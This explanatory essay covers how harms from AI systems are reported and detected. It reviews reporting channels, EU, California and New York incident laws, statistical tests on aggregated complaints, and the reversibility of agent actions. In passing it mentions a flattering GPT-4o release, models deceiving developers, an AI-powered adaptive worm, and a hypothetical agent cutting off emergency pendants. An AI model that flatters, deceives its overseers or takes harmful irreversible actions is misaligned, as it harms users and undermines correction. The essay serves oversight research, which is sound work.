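The easiest way for a user to report a chatbot's reply is to click the thumbs-down button below it. This takes a second, and the company learns exactly which reply the user disliked. But the click alone does not show whether the reply contained a typo or caused serious harm. People outside the conversation cannot use the button, and a user who discovers the harm months later has to find the old chat first.

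For anything more serious, a person has to choose among separate systems with different rules. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 of them, including channels run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, government and university security teams, and public databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Many AI researchers who look for flaws did not know about the existing channels, even those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so ordinary users are probably even less likely to know about them.

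A reporting channel may not accept the kind of problem a person has. Some systems take only security vulnerabilities (weaknesses an attacker could exploit), and others take only incidents that have already happened. Google sorted prompt attacks into four categories and accepted three in its vulnerability program. The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. Longer forms help the recipient, but fewer people complete them, and most forms still missed details that developers need. For example, Claude has several versions and is available through many other companies' products, but most systems recorded only the model's name or left other details to an open text box.

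Only 3 of the 12 systems let people report anonymously: Anthropic's vulnerability program, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University and the AI Incident Database. The other nine shut out some people who fear an operator they depend on. Few of the 12 warn reporters about evidence that is illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children. A parent who attached such an image to prove what an AI had produced could be committing a crime.

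Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect a competitor's model. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that someone could spend a day or more filling out forms to tell a dozen organizations about one flaw.

The AI Incident Database is the best-known public collection. It records events in which an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed someone or something, and groups the reports about each event. Its form has 19 fields, 7 of them required. Since the database relies largely on news articles, it is good at keeping a lasting public record of events that attracted attention, such as a crash or a scandal. It can easily miss a needless medical test or a bad insurance contract, because no journalist is likely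 to write about one. It also can't show how common a harm is, since a rise in entries may reflect more harm, more use of AI or more press interest.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to fix some of these problems and released it as a demo in June and July 2026. A reporter first answers yes or no to whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the system refers her to the proper authorities and does not take the report. Otherwise it shows only the questions that fit her case, with six required fields and up to 30 available. The system then suggests which developers, security teams and databases should get the report, and produces a machine-readable file for them. At its release, the demo could deliver reports to only a few organizations.

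This would save a security researcher a lot of work, but it is less clear that it would bring in many more affected people. The 49 experts came from developers, universities, security groups and policy organizations, and included no ordinary users. The designers have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI raises the reporting rate. FLARE-AI protects reporters' privacy by not keeping the reports centrally, but this also means that no one there can see whether 40 people have described the same fault. To estimate the number of unreported cases from duplicates, the recipients would have to pool their records.

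### Reporting laws in December 2026

The European Union, California and New York have each given the public some way to complain to the government about AI, but they impose firmer duties on companies.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Who must act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents | 15 days after learning of the incident; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread breach or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider must investigate; the national authority must take measures within 7 days of the report | In practice, 2 December 2027 |
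| EU AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act may complain | None | The national authority must take the complaint into account | 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents; the public may | 15 days for developers, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may review the public's | January 2026 |
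| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents; the public may | 72 hours for developers, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | A new state office, DIGIT, must review developers' reports and may review the public's | 1 January 2027 |

The first set of amendments to the EU's AI Act took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that they postpone the rules for the Act's main list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring and credit, to 2 December 2027. Some other high-risk systems have until 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

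Articles 73 and 85 are in a different chapter from the postponed rules and fall under the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking* still gave that date after the amendments had passed. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among the postponed ones, so providers seem to have little to report under it before December 2027.

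The right to complain under Article 85 is already useful in some cases. On 2 December 2026, the Act's ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent took effect. A woman who finds such images of herself can complain to the national authority even if she has never used the system. The authority must consider her complaint in its work, but Article 85 does not entitle her to a decision in her case. The article also covers only breaches of the Act, and a system that complies with the Act can still cause serious harm.

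The American laws apply to frontier developers, companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains what counts as a critical safety incident in New York. Losing control of the model counts if it causes death or injury, as does theft of the model's weights. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, through means such as weapons or cyberattacks. A model's deception of its developer counts if it clearly raises that risk. California's definition is very similar. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that an inaccurate answer, a malfunction or a complaint does not automatically qualify.

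New York opened its portal for developers on 10 November 2026, and Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) notes that the public will also be able to report suspected incidents. Under the law, printed in full in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a member of the public must explain why the incident qualifies as critical and indicate whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of the model, which an outsider can hardly know.

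The office "shall" review reports from developers and "may" review those from the public. From 2028 it must publish anonymous totals each year, but only for incidents it has reviewed, so it need not count public reports it hasn't reviewed. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. This exemption protects trade secrets and security, but it also keeps people who file reports from finding out whether others have had the same problem, as happened for years to the sub-postmasters. The office is also new. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time appointment in September.

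New York's 72 hours are much shorter than California's 15 days, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* also notes. For hindsight auditing, that difference may matter less than when the deadline starts to run. In all three places, it starts to run when the company learns of the incident or has good reason to believe one occurred. If harmed users stay silent for a year, the company can report a year after the damage and still be on time. A developer also has some reason not to search hard for incidents, although New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones. The RAISE Act does not let harmed people sue over violations, but they keep any claims they have under other laws.

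The main criticism of New York's approach came in October, when Matias and Zhang (2026) argued in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that a threshold based on computing power cannot account for AI agents. How much harm an agent can do also depends on its tools, its autonomy and where people use it. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models on local computers could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of an open model usually can't see what happens on other people's machines, so a reporting duty on developers alone would miss such incidents. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that supply and deploy a system, with common standards and less work for the people who report.

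The narrow rule leaves out nearly all the harms that affected people are best placed to notice. The household company probably bought its model from another firm, so it would not be a frontier developer, and the mother's fall would not be a critical safety incident. In Europe, an agent that compares phone contracts is probably not a high-risk system either. The daughter could complain under ordinary consumer law or to a telephone regulator, if she knows which one. Otherwise she can only report the problem through the company's app. The case for the narrow rule is that a computing threshold is easy to check, and an office with few staff might not cope with reports from every business that uses a chatbot.

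## How separate reports become evidence of a pattern

When the daughter complains through the app that her mother's pendant has stopped working, the household company can restore the phone line and close the case. But nobody can tell from her complaint alone whether the agent has been cutting off pendants all over the country. The sub-postmasters could not tell whether their problem was widespread either, while Post Office staff were telling each of them that nobody else had it. Somebody has to compare the complaints and work out whether there are more than one would expect.

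### What a reporting scheme needs

Dai and colleagues proposed aggregated individual reporting for AI. Each scheme evaluates one system, such as ChatGPT or a bank's loan algorithm. The affected population is everyone who interacts with that system or feels its effects. Any of them may file a report, and an administrator collects the reports.

A scheme qualifies if people report specific experiences with the system, the administrator combines the reports over time into an evaluation of it, and the administrator is committed to acting on certain results. The AI Incident Database doesn't qualify, because it collects news events about any AI system. Most bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws, don't qualify either, because the company fixes the flaws one by one. As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme in mainstream use for AI that met all three conditions.

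Possible administrators differ in what they know and what they can do about a problem. The company that runs the AI knows the date of every update and can roll one back, but it can also ignore a bad result or keep it quiet. A nonprofit can go to the press or to court, but it knows little beyond what people send it, and its funding may run out. A hospital that buys software for writing up appointments can't repair it, but it can collect its doctors' reports of errors, warn them about the kinds of notes the software gets wrong, and press the vendor for a fix.

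### Bank complaints and vaccine reports

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank or lender concerned, which must respond to the customer. But as far as Dai and colleagues know, patterns in the complaints have never led to enforcement or new laws. Academics have found troubling patterns in the same data, so the lack of action comes from how the bureau designed the system.

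Two federal health agencies, the CDC and the FDA, jointly run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) to find patterns. Shimabukuro, Nguyen and colleagues explain in *Safety monitoring in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* that the system accepts reports from anyone and does not judge whether the vaccine caused the problem. From 2011 to 2014 it received about 30,000 US reports a year. Health professionals filed 38% of them, manufacturers 30%, and patients and parents 14%. About 7% were serious, and staff requested medical records for those.

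VAERS does not record how many people received a vaccine or how many fell ill without reporting it. Analysts can partly get around this with the proportional reporting ratio, which compares reports only with other reports:

ratio = (share of this vaccine's reports that mention the problem) / (share of other vaccines' reports that mention it).

The household company could use the same ratio. Suppose 40 of 200 complaints about one phone supplier concern dead lines, compared with 50 of 1,000 complaints about all the others. The ratio is 20% / 5% = 4, and the company can calculate it without knowing how many customers each supplier has. VAERS analysts treat a ratio of at least 2 as a signal if there are at least three reports and chance doesn't easily explain the difference.

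The ratio also depends on what else people complain about. If the same supplier gets another 600 complaints about wrong bills, dead lines make up only 40 of its 800 complaints, or 5%. The ratio falls to 1 and the signal disappears, although just as many lines are dead. Even a strong signal doesn't prove that a vaccine caused anything, so the agencies follow it up by reviewing the cases and, if necessary, running studies with better data.

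### Counting the people who did not report

Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) went further by measuring how much people used the system. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, offered an extension that let volunteers flag any YouTube video they regretted watching. From July 2020 to May 2021, 37,380 people installed it, and 1,662 of them sent 3,362 reports. The extension also counted how many videos each volunteer watched, including volunteers who never reported anything.

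YouTube had recommended 71% of the videos in the reports, but this is weak evidence against its recommendations because YouTube has said that they drive about 70% of all viewing time. The rate of reports per video watched is a fairer comparison. Volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched, and 9.6 of every 10,000 they had found by searching.

The rate was also higher in countries where English is not the main language, at 17.5 per 10,000 compared with 11.0. Mozilla took this as a sign that YouTube has a bigger problem there, but acknowledged that cultural differences in reporting might contribute. The whole gap could be explained if people in those countries were 1.6 times as likely to report a bad video. The comparison between recommendations and searches is more reliable, because presumably much the same people were reporting both.

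YouTube responded publicly to the study but never said whether it had changed its algorithm as a result. Dai and colleagues still count the study as a success for aggregating reports, because the company could no longer dismiss each bad experience as an isolated case.

### Testing while the reports arrive

Mozilla analyzed its reports after ten months of collecting them, but an administrator who wants to stop a harm early has to look at reports as they arrive. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) designed a test for this in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*. The administrator lists groups that might be suffering more than others, such as men aged 18 to 29, and compares each group's share of the reports with its share of all users. A group with 10% of the users and 30% of the reports is over-represented by a factor of 3. The test looks for groups whose true factor is above a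 threshold, β.

A group can be over-represented because it suffers more harm or because it reports more readily, and the two effects multiply:

share of reports / share of users = relative risk × relative reporting.

Relative risk here is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate for all users. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per harm, divided by the same figure for all users. If the administrator can assume that relative reporting is at most *b*, a group whose share of reports is at least β times its share of users has a relative risk of at least β/*b*. In Dai and colleagues' example, no group's relative reporting exceeds 1.25, and one group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of users. Its relative risk is then at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, so it suffers harm at least 40% more often than average.

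A wrong value of *b* can reverse the conclusion. In the earlier example, a discount was wrongly canceled for 100 app users and 400 customers with mailed bills. Suppose each group makes up half of all customers. The app users send 30 of the 50 complaints, so they are over-represented by 60% / 50% = 1.2. But they are only a fifth of the harmed customers, so their relative risk is 20% / 50% = 0.4. Their relative reporting is 3, because 30% of them complained compared with 10% of all harmed customers, and dividing 1.2 by 3 gives the correct relative risk of 0.4. An administrator who assumed that both groups reported equally would have helped the app users, even though the customers with mailed bills were harmed at a higher rate.

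The administrator also needs a rule for when to raise the alarm. An ordinary significance test assumes that she chose the number of reports in advance. If she runs one at the 5% level after every new report, her chance of eventually raising a false alarm is far above 5%.

Dai and colleagues' preferred solution is to imagine a gambler for each group. He starts with £1 and, before each report, bets that it will come from his group. The game is exactly fair if the group's true share of reports is β times its share of users, *u*, and he can expect to lose if the share is lower. After report number *t*, his wealth is

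*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ × (1 + *s*ₜ(*x*ₜ − β*u*)).

Here *x*ₜ is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 if it did not. The stake *s*ₜ is between 0 and 1, and the test sets it from the earlier reports, betting more when the group has been turning up often. (The paper writes the same rule with logarithms.)

If a game is fair or unfavorable to you, your chance of ever multiplying your money by 100 is at most 1 in 100, no matter how long you play. So if the administrator flags the group when the gambler's wealth reaches 1/α times its starting value, her chance of ever flagging it wrongly is at most α, even if she checks after every report.

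Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and β is 1.5, so β*u* is 0.15. At the full stake of 1, a report from the group multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.85, and any other report multiplies it by 0.85. If 15% of reports come from the group, the average multiplier is exactly 1. If 30% do, the gambler's wealth grows by about 7% per report in the long run.

Testing more groups creates more chances for a false alarm. With *k* groups, Dai and colleagues therefore require a wealth of *k*/α, which limits the chance of wrongly flagging any group to α. For 29 groups and α = 0.1, this means £290 instead of £10. Because wealth grows exponentially, the higher threshold only raises the number of reports the gambler in the example needs from 33 to about 80. Ten times as many groups would add only another 33.

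A milder correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the flags, rather than the chance of getting even one false alarm. *Reported adverse events following monovalent varicella vaccination in children aged 1–12 years*, an analysis of VAERS reports from 1995 to 2026, uses this kind of correction.

### Replaying the myocarditis reports

Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, is a rare side effect of the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 and mainly affects young men. Dai and colleagues ran their betting test on the VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis, in the order they arrived. They used 29 groups defined by age and sex, with α = 0.1 and β = 2. The test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May, when most of that age group was not yet eligible for a vaccine.

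CDC's *COVID-19 VaST Work Group Report* (2021) records that a group of safety advisers, who had been reviewing vaccine data every week, heard several presentations on myocarditis on 17 May. *Cases of Myocarditis/Pericarditis after Receipt of mRNA Vaccines*, a notice from ACPHD, a California county's health department, says the group concluded that there had been relatively few reports, mostly in adolescents and young adults, and more often in males. The test would have picked out young men eight weeks before those presentations.

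The researchers had the advantage of knowing which side effect to look for, but the CDC and FDA had been watching for myocarditis, among other conditions, since vaccinations began in December 2020, according to *Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US* (Oster, Shay and colleagues, 2022). Testing 20 conditions would have raised the amount the gambler needed from £290 to £5,800. If the gambler's money grew at a steady rate, reaching that amount would take about 50% more reports, so the flag would probably still have come in April.

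Dai and colleagues chose β = 2 on the assumption that no group sends false reports at more than twice the average reporting rate. Under that assumption alone, the flag shows only that some of the young men's reports were true, not that the vaccine caused their myocarditis. In insurance records from 2017 to 2019, which Oster and colleagues used as a baseline, men aged 18 to 24 developed myocarditis more than twice as often as men in their forties and more than four times as often as women their own age. Young men would therefore have been over-represented among the reports even if the vaccine had been harmless. Their higher baseline rate is a less plausible explanation for the flag at β = 3, where the test still flagged them after 80 reports, on 5 April.

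The comparison with normal rates is much stronger evidence. Oster and colleagues found 105.9 cases per million second doses of the Pfizer vaccine among boys aged 16 and 17 within a week of the injection. The normal rate would have produced about 1.3. A difference that large doesn't depend on delicate assumptions about reporting, and any cases doctors failed to report would make it larger. For the household agent, the equivalent is the earlier comparison of dead phone lines in switched and unswitched households. The betting test is better suited to deciding when to start such a comparison.

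### Simulated complaints about mortgages

Journalists at The Markup found that US lenders' mortgage decisions in 2019 differed by race even among applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues wanted to know whether complaints could have revealed this. They counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant's debts were at a healthy level for their income. No complaints existed, so they simulated them from about 183,000 refusals by three large lenders and defined 115 groups by race, sex and age.

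Many of the simulated complaints came from people who had not suffered this harm, because applicants with heavy debts could complain too. The researchers tried three patterns of complaining and ran the betting test on 100 random orderings of each. These are the average results for the first group flagged:

| Who complains most readily | Reports needed at β = 1.2 | True relative risk | Reports needed at β = 1.8 | True relative risk |
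|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All refused applicants equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Applicants with weak finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test did better here than its guarantee. When applicants with weak finances complained most, one group's relative reporting, *b*, reached 2.7. A flag at β = 1.2 then guarantees only that the group's relative risk is at least 1.2 / 2.7, or about 0.44, which is no evidence of extra harm. Yet the groups that the test flagged first did have a high risk, on average.

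Other versions of the test were less reliable. One version stops sooner, but its guarantee holds only approximately. At β = 1.6, when applicants with weak finances complained most, the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of just 1.05. A more cautious version needed about three times as many reports as the betting test at β = 1.2. At β = 1.8, when applicants with healthy finances complained most, it raised no alarm within 40,000 reports in any of the 100 runs.

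The betting test needed 11 to 26 times as many reports when β was raised from 1.2 to 1.8. Dai and colleagues therefore advise starting with a low β and then rerunning the test on the same reports with higher values, which their mathematics permits. This gives the administrator an early warning, then a better idea of the severity.

### Harms the test would miss

The administrator has to know each group's share of the affected population. This is easy for the household agent's customers, but nobody has a list of the people who live upstairs from them. A chatbot company may not know its users' ages, and an outside group knows even less about them.

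Patterns that affect small groups take many more reports to detect. In the earlier example, a group with 10% of the users and 30% of the reports needed about 80 reports to reach £290. A group with 1% of the users and 3% of the reports is also over-represented by a factor of three, but it needs about 960. If one customer in a hundred depends on an emergency pendant, a fault that could kill them might not be detected until about 960 reports have come in.

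A harm that affects all groups equally doesn't change their shares of the reports, so the test can't detect it however many reports arrive. The flattery in the April 2025 version of GPT‑4o was roughly this kind of harm. The forecast-error test described earlier doesn't have this weakness, because it compares failures with a promised rate rather than comparing groups. But groups don't have to be demographic. Dai and colleagues suggest using the batch of a medicine as the group, to find out whether the factory made some batches badly. An AI company could do the same with model versions. If a new version handles 20% of conversations but draws 60% of the reports, the test will soon flag it, even if it treats all its users equally badly.

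The test also requires someone to name the harm first. Customers' complaints about the dead pendants might be filed under phones, medical equipment and customer service. Software that groups free-text reports by similarity can help, and Dai and colleagues describe a hospital project that did this with clinicians' notes on errors by an AI scribe. But the administrator can't use the same reports both to discover a pattern and to prove it, since some cluster will always look striking by chance. She can find the pattern in March's complaints, then start the gambler with £1 on those that arrive from April.

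None of this detects harm that nobody reports. A group that never complains has a 0% share of the reports, so it looks the safest. Its silence also raises the other groups' shares, so the test may flag a group that is harmed no more than average.

### Publicity and false reports

News coverage can increase reports without any new harm. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome*, which covers 21 years of VAERS data, warns that public attention stimulates reporting, particularly during events like the Covid vaccination campaign. A simple count of reports is hard to interpret at such times. The betting test is less affected, because if a news story makes every group twice as likely to report, each group's share of the reports stays the same.

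It fails when news coverage focuses on one group. After newspapers report on young men with heart trouble following a vaccination, a young man with chest pain and his doctor are both more likely to suspect the vaccine. His group's relative reporting rises, and the administrator's assumed *b* may no longer hold. One defense is to record when the coverage began and check how much the gambler had already won by then. A widely shared post can have the same effect on a smaller scale if it brings in fifty reports from people much like the person who wrote it.

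People may also lie. Dai and colleagues mention review bombing, in which a crowd floods a product with bad reviews, as a warning for reporting schemes. The betting test's guarantee covers only false alarms due to chance, and lies could easily trigger one. At the full stake in the earlier example, ten reports in a row from the group would turn £1 into about £470, well over the £290 needed. The real test has to build up its stake first, so it would take somewhat more reports, but one person with a few dozen fake accounts could submit enough.

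False reports can also hide a pattern. Suppose 30 of 100 genuine reports come from a group that makes up 10% of users. If somebody adds 100 fake reports from other groups, the group's share of reports drops to 15%, the share at which the game is fair, and the gambler stops winning. A company that wanted to avoid a flag would have a reason to add fake reports, which is an argument against letting it run the scheme alone.

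The household company could make both tricks harder by tying each report to a customer account and counting one report per account for each fault. Mozilla instead left out its two most active volunteers, who had sent 231 and 109 reports, because the next most active had sent only 65. Leaving them out makes sense for estimating what an average user experiences. But the same rule could have excluded Lee Castleton, who called the Post Office's helpline 91 times, and counting him once would be better than leaving him out.

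The strongest defense is to check the reports against records. Oster and colleagues write that when CDC staff reviewed 1,991 reports of myocarditis, 1,626 met the agency's definition, 208 did not, and 157 lacked the information needed to decide. Even if none of the 157 met the definition, more than 80% of the reports did. An administrator with less money could check a random sample from the group that the test has flagged. If the records confirm 40 out of 50, she can be fairly confident that between about 70% and 90% of the group's reports are genuine. For AI, the transcript can replace the medical record, if somebody has kept it.

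Paying for reports that turn out to be true, or penalizing people caught lying, would also discourage false reports. But these defenses also keep out some honest ones. If the company accepts complaints only from account holders, the mother upstairs can't file one. Requiring a transcript excludes anyone harmed by someone else's conversation.

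## How much harm is done before correction, and what can be undone

When the household company's alarm goes off, its agent has already been harming customers for some time, and the harm continues until somebody fixes the fault. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the damage.

Let *H* be the number of customers the fault harms each day, counting each harm on the day the agent acts. A share *s* of the harms lead to a report that correctly blames the agent, and each of these reports arrives *L* days after the action (the reporting latency). The company raises an alarm after *k* such reports and then takes *R* days to stop the fault.

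On average, the agent has to harm *k*/*s* customers before *k* of them are people who will report it. That takes *k*/(*sH*) days. The last of the *k* reports then takes *L* days to arrive, and the company needs another *R* days to respond. The agent harms *H* customers on each of these days, so the total is

*H* × (*k*/(*sH*) + *L* + *R*) = *k*/*s* + *H*(*L* + *R*).

The first term is the number of harms it takes to produce enough reports, and it doesn't depend on *H*. If the company doubles in size, reports come in twice as fast, but the same number of people are harmed before there are enough of them. The second term is the harm done while reports are on their way and while the company is responding, and it grows with both scale and delay.

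Suppose the fault harms 100 customers a day. Half of them notice, 40% of those trace the harm to the agent, and 5% of those report it, so *s* = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.01. If the alarm needs 30 reports, the latency is 60 days and the response takes 10 days, the total is

30/0.01 + 100 × (60 + 10) = 3,000 + 7,000 = 10,000 harms

over 100 days. If reports arrived at once, it would be 3,000 + 1,000 = 4,000.

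| Improvement | Harms if the company gets halfway (or doubles the share) | Harms at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| More harms end in a report | 8,500 (2% do) | 7,030 (all do) |
| The alarm needs fewer reports | 8,500 (15 reports) | 7,100 (1 report) |
| The company responds faster | 9,500 (5 days) | 9,000 (at once) |
| Reports arrive sooner | 7,000 (30 days) | 4,000 (at once) |

Shortening the latency helps most. Halving it spares 3,000 people, slightly more than if every harm led to a report. The company could call each household a week after a switch and ask whether the phone, and everything plugged into it, still works. With a latency of 7 days, the total falls to 4,700, even if the share of people who report doesn't rise. But a call after a week won't reveal a bad exclusion in an insurance policy.

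Which improvement prevents the most harm depends on scale. At 10 harms a day, the total is 3,700. Doubling the share of reports would spare 1,500 people, while halving the latency would spare 300. At 1,000 harms a day, the first 3,000 harms occur in three days, and the delays add 70,000 more. At ChatGPT's scale, many people could be harmed even in the five days that the flattering version of GPT‑4o lasted.

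Some harms also surface sooner than others, which can reduce the total. If half surface immediately and half after 120 days, the average delay is still 60 days, but the first half alone will produce 30 reports by day 60. The company will then stop the fault on day 70, after 7,000 harms instead of 10,000. People whose harms surface early protect the others by reporting them, unless the agent comes to favour harms that all surface late.

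The least certain number in the example is *s*, since few companies know what share of harmed people report the harm. If *s* were 0.2% instead of 1%, the first term alone would be 15,000.

### What a correction can do for people already harmed

By day 100, when the company stops the fault, only 40 customers have reported it. Another 60 will report it later, and the remaining 9,900 harmed customers never will. To help them, the company has to search its own records for every home where the agent did the same thing. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that keep running and remember past work, recommends linking each outside effect to the records that justified it, so that one bad record leads to a limited list of effects to repair. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any way to roll back an agent's actions.

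The company's options then depend on the harm. *Task-State Governance* (2026) divides software agents' actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible ones. An agent that has sent a mistaken notification can compensate by sending a cancellation, but it can't restore an archive it has permanently deleted or reverse a completed financial settlement. The household company can reverse some bad switches by moving the customer back. It can refund an overcharge, which compensates the customer but doesn't undo a cold January spent with the heating off to pay the bill. If the woman upstairs has fallen and died while her pendant wasn't working, the company can only prevent a repeat.

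These categories are not sharply separated. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because the past can't be changed. Even if the phone line is perfectly restored, there were still two months in which the pendant would not have worked.

Whether an action can be reversed also depends on circumstances that its name doesn't reveal. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools that AI agents use into five classes of reversibility. In their experiments with files, databases and web browsers, recovery depended on whether the earlier state had been saved and on what had changed since. The labels supplied with the tools disagreed with the researchers' draft classes for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. A reviewer went through some of the tools with AI help and approved 148 ratings,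 of which only 75 matched the researchers'. An overseer who assumes that an action can be undone may therefore be relying on one person's guess.

The company also has to correct the agent, which is more reliable if it has kept the old version. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) compared restoring a saved copy of an agent's instructions with having an AI write new instructions to undo a change. The saved copy restored the original behaviour. With the new instructions, about one task in six came out differently, but the average score hardly moved because failures became successes about as often as the reverse. The test was small and covered three very similar rewrites, but it suggests that a company relying on the average score could wrongly conclude that it had restored the agent. Neither method undoes what the agent did to users before it was corrected.

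### The value of keeping a choice open

An agent should need a better reason to risk harms that can't be repaired. In the 1970s, economists studied how much better that reason should be for decisions about natural land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a decision to develop land when the consequences are uncertain and more information will arrive later. Because a cleared forest can't be recovered, preserving it this year keeps both options open for next year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines the term in its title as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

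The household agent faces a small version of this with the two-year contract from the earlier example. Signing now is worth £88 on average, because the contract saves £120 for the 90% of households that stay and costs £200 for the 10% that move. Suppose a household won't know until spring whether it is moving, and waiting until then reduces the saving by £10. If the agent waited and learned nothing, it would sign anyway, and the average saving would be

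0.9 × £110 − 0.1 × £200 = £79.

If it learns in spring which households are moving, it signs only for those that stay, and the average is 0.9 × £110 = £99.

The £20 difference is the quasi-option value. An agent that ignores it values waiting at £79 and signs now for £88. If the agent counts the £20, waiting is worth £99, so it waits. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) describes the correction as a tax on the irreversible choice. If the agent deducted £20 from the value of signing now, it would compare £68 with £79 and correctly wait. Signing now is therefore the better choice only if its expected savings exceed £79 by more than £20.

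Under Arrow and Fisher's analysis, an irreversible action can still be right. If waiting would cost the household more than about £22 in lost savings, the agent should sign now. Waiting can also do irreversible damage. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where warming continues while a government waits for the science to improve.

The argument assumes the information will arrive whether or not anyone acts, which is a more serious difficulty for hindsight auditing. The household will know by spring if it is moving, but a company may learn that pendants depend on the old phone line only because its agent has cut some off. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning and agree that it strengthens the case for taking some action. Their example is oil off the California coast, where nobody can find out how much there is without drilling exploratory wells.

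How much action is justified then depends on how much is needed to get the information, and one well may be enough. Fisher and Hanemann also think that people can often get the information some other way, as biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without clearing it. The company could likewise ask its phone suppliers which devices need the old line. If it can learn only by acting, the sensible course is a small trial, preferably one it can reverse.

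A trial works only if the company asks the people in it what happened. Suppose the agent changes 1,000 contracts a day and one change in ten does harm. The company lets it make 1,000 changes, which harm 100 customers, and then pauses it for 60 days. If the company waits for complaints, it can expect only one of the 30 it needs. If it contacts all 1,000 households, about 50 people who have noticed a problem can report it. The company knows which households' contracts were changed, so it can compare them with others and doesn't need the customers to work out the cause. It would find the fault after 100 harms instead of 10,000.

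### Undo, delayed commitment and limits on damage

Software designers have tried to build these ideas into the systems that carry out an agent's actions. In an early example, *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that people usually find it easier to check what an AI's action has done than to check the code beforehand, just as it is easier to judge a cake by tasting it than by reading its recipe. They conceded that an audit report might be an exception, because the process used to produce it matters. To make checking afterwards safe, their system relied on undoing actions where possible and limiting the damage where it wasn't.

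For a database, GoEX offered two ways to undo an agent's changes. It could hold them in an unfinished transaction until the user approved them or rolled them back, which was reliable but slower. Or it could have a language model write a reverse operation, test both the change and its reversal on a small artificial copy of the database, and then make the change immediately. The second method suited systems with many users, but the reverse operation might fail. For actions on websites and apps, GoEX kept a record of which reversals had worked before, so a new kind of action could go wrong once before anyone knew whether it could be reversed.

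Nobody can unsend an email after the first few moments, so GoEX allowed users to let the agent read email but not send any. Patil and colleagues thought people might accept the risk of the agent sending a pizza to the wrong address but still not give it access to their bank account.

Later systems put more weight on delaying the effects of an agent's actions. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats a whole task as a single transaction. The agent edits files in a temporary copy, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. When the task is done, the system checks everything together, including which information went into each message, and either releases it all or discards it. This catches problems that no single step reveals, such as a password that an agent reads in a log, includes in a summary and is about to post in a company chat. In 45 risky test tasks,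 existing defences stopped the bad result in time in 14, and Cordon stopped it in all 45.

But Cordon's check comes before anyone outside sees the effects, when nobody affected has had a chance to complain, so it can catch only what a set of rules can recognise. To give people that chance, a system would have to delay the irreversible step until after the reporting latency, and no customer would accept a 60-day wait for each email. A delay is more realistic for a phone contract. The company could pay to keep the old line working alongside the new one for two months, and a customer whose pendant stopped working on the new line could go back.

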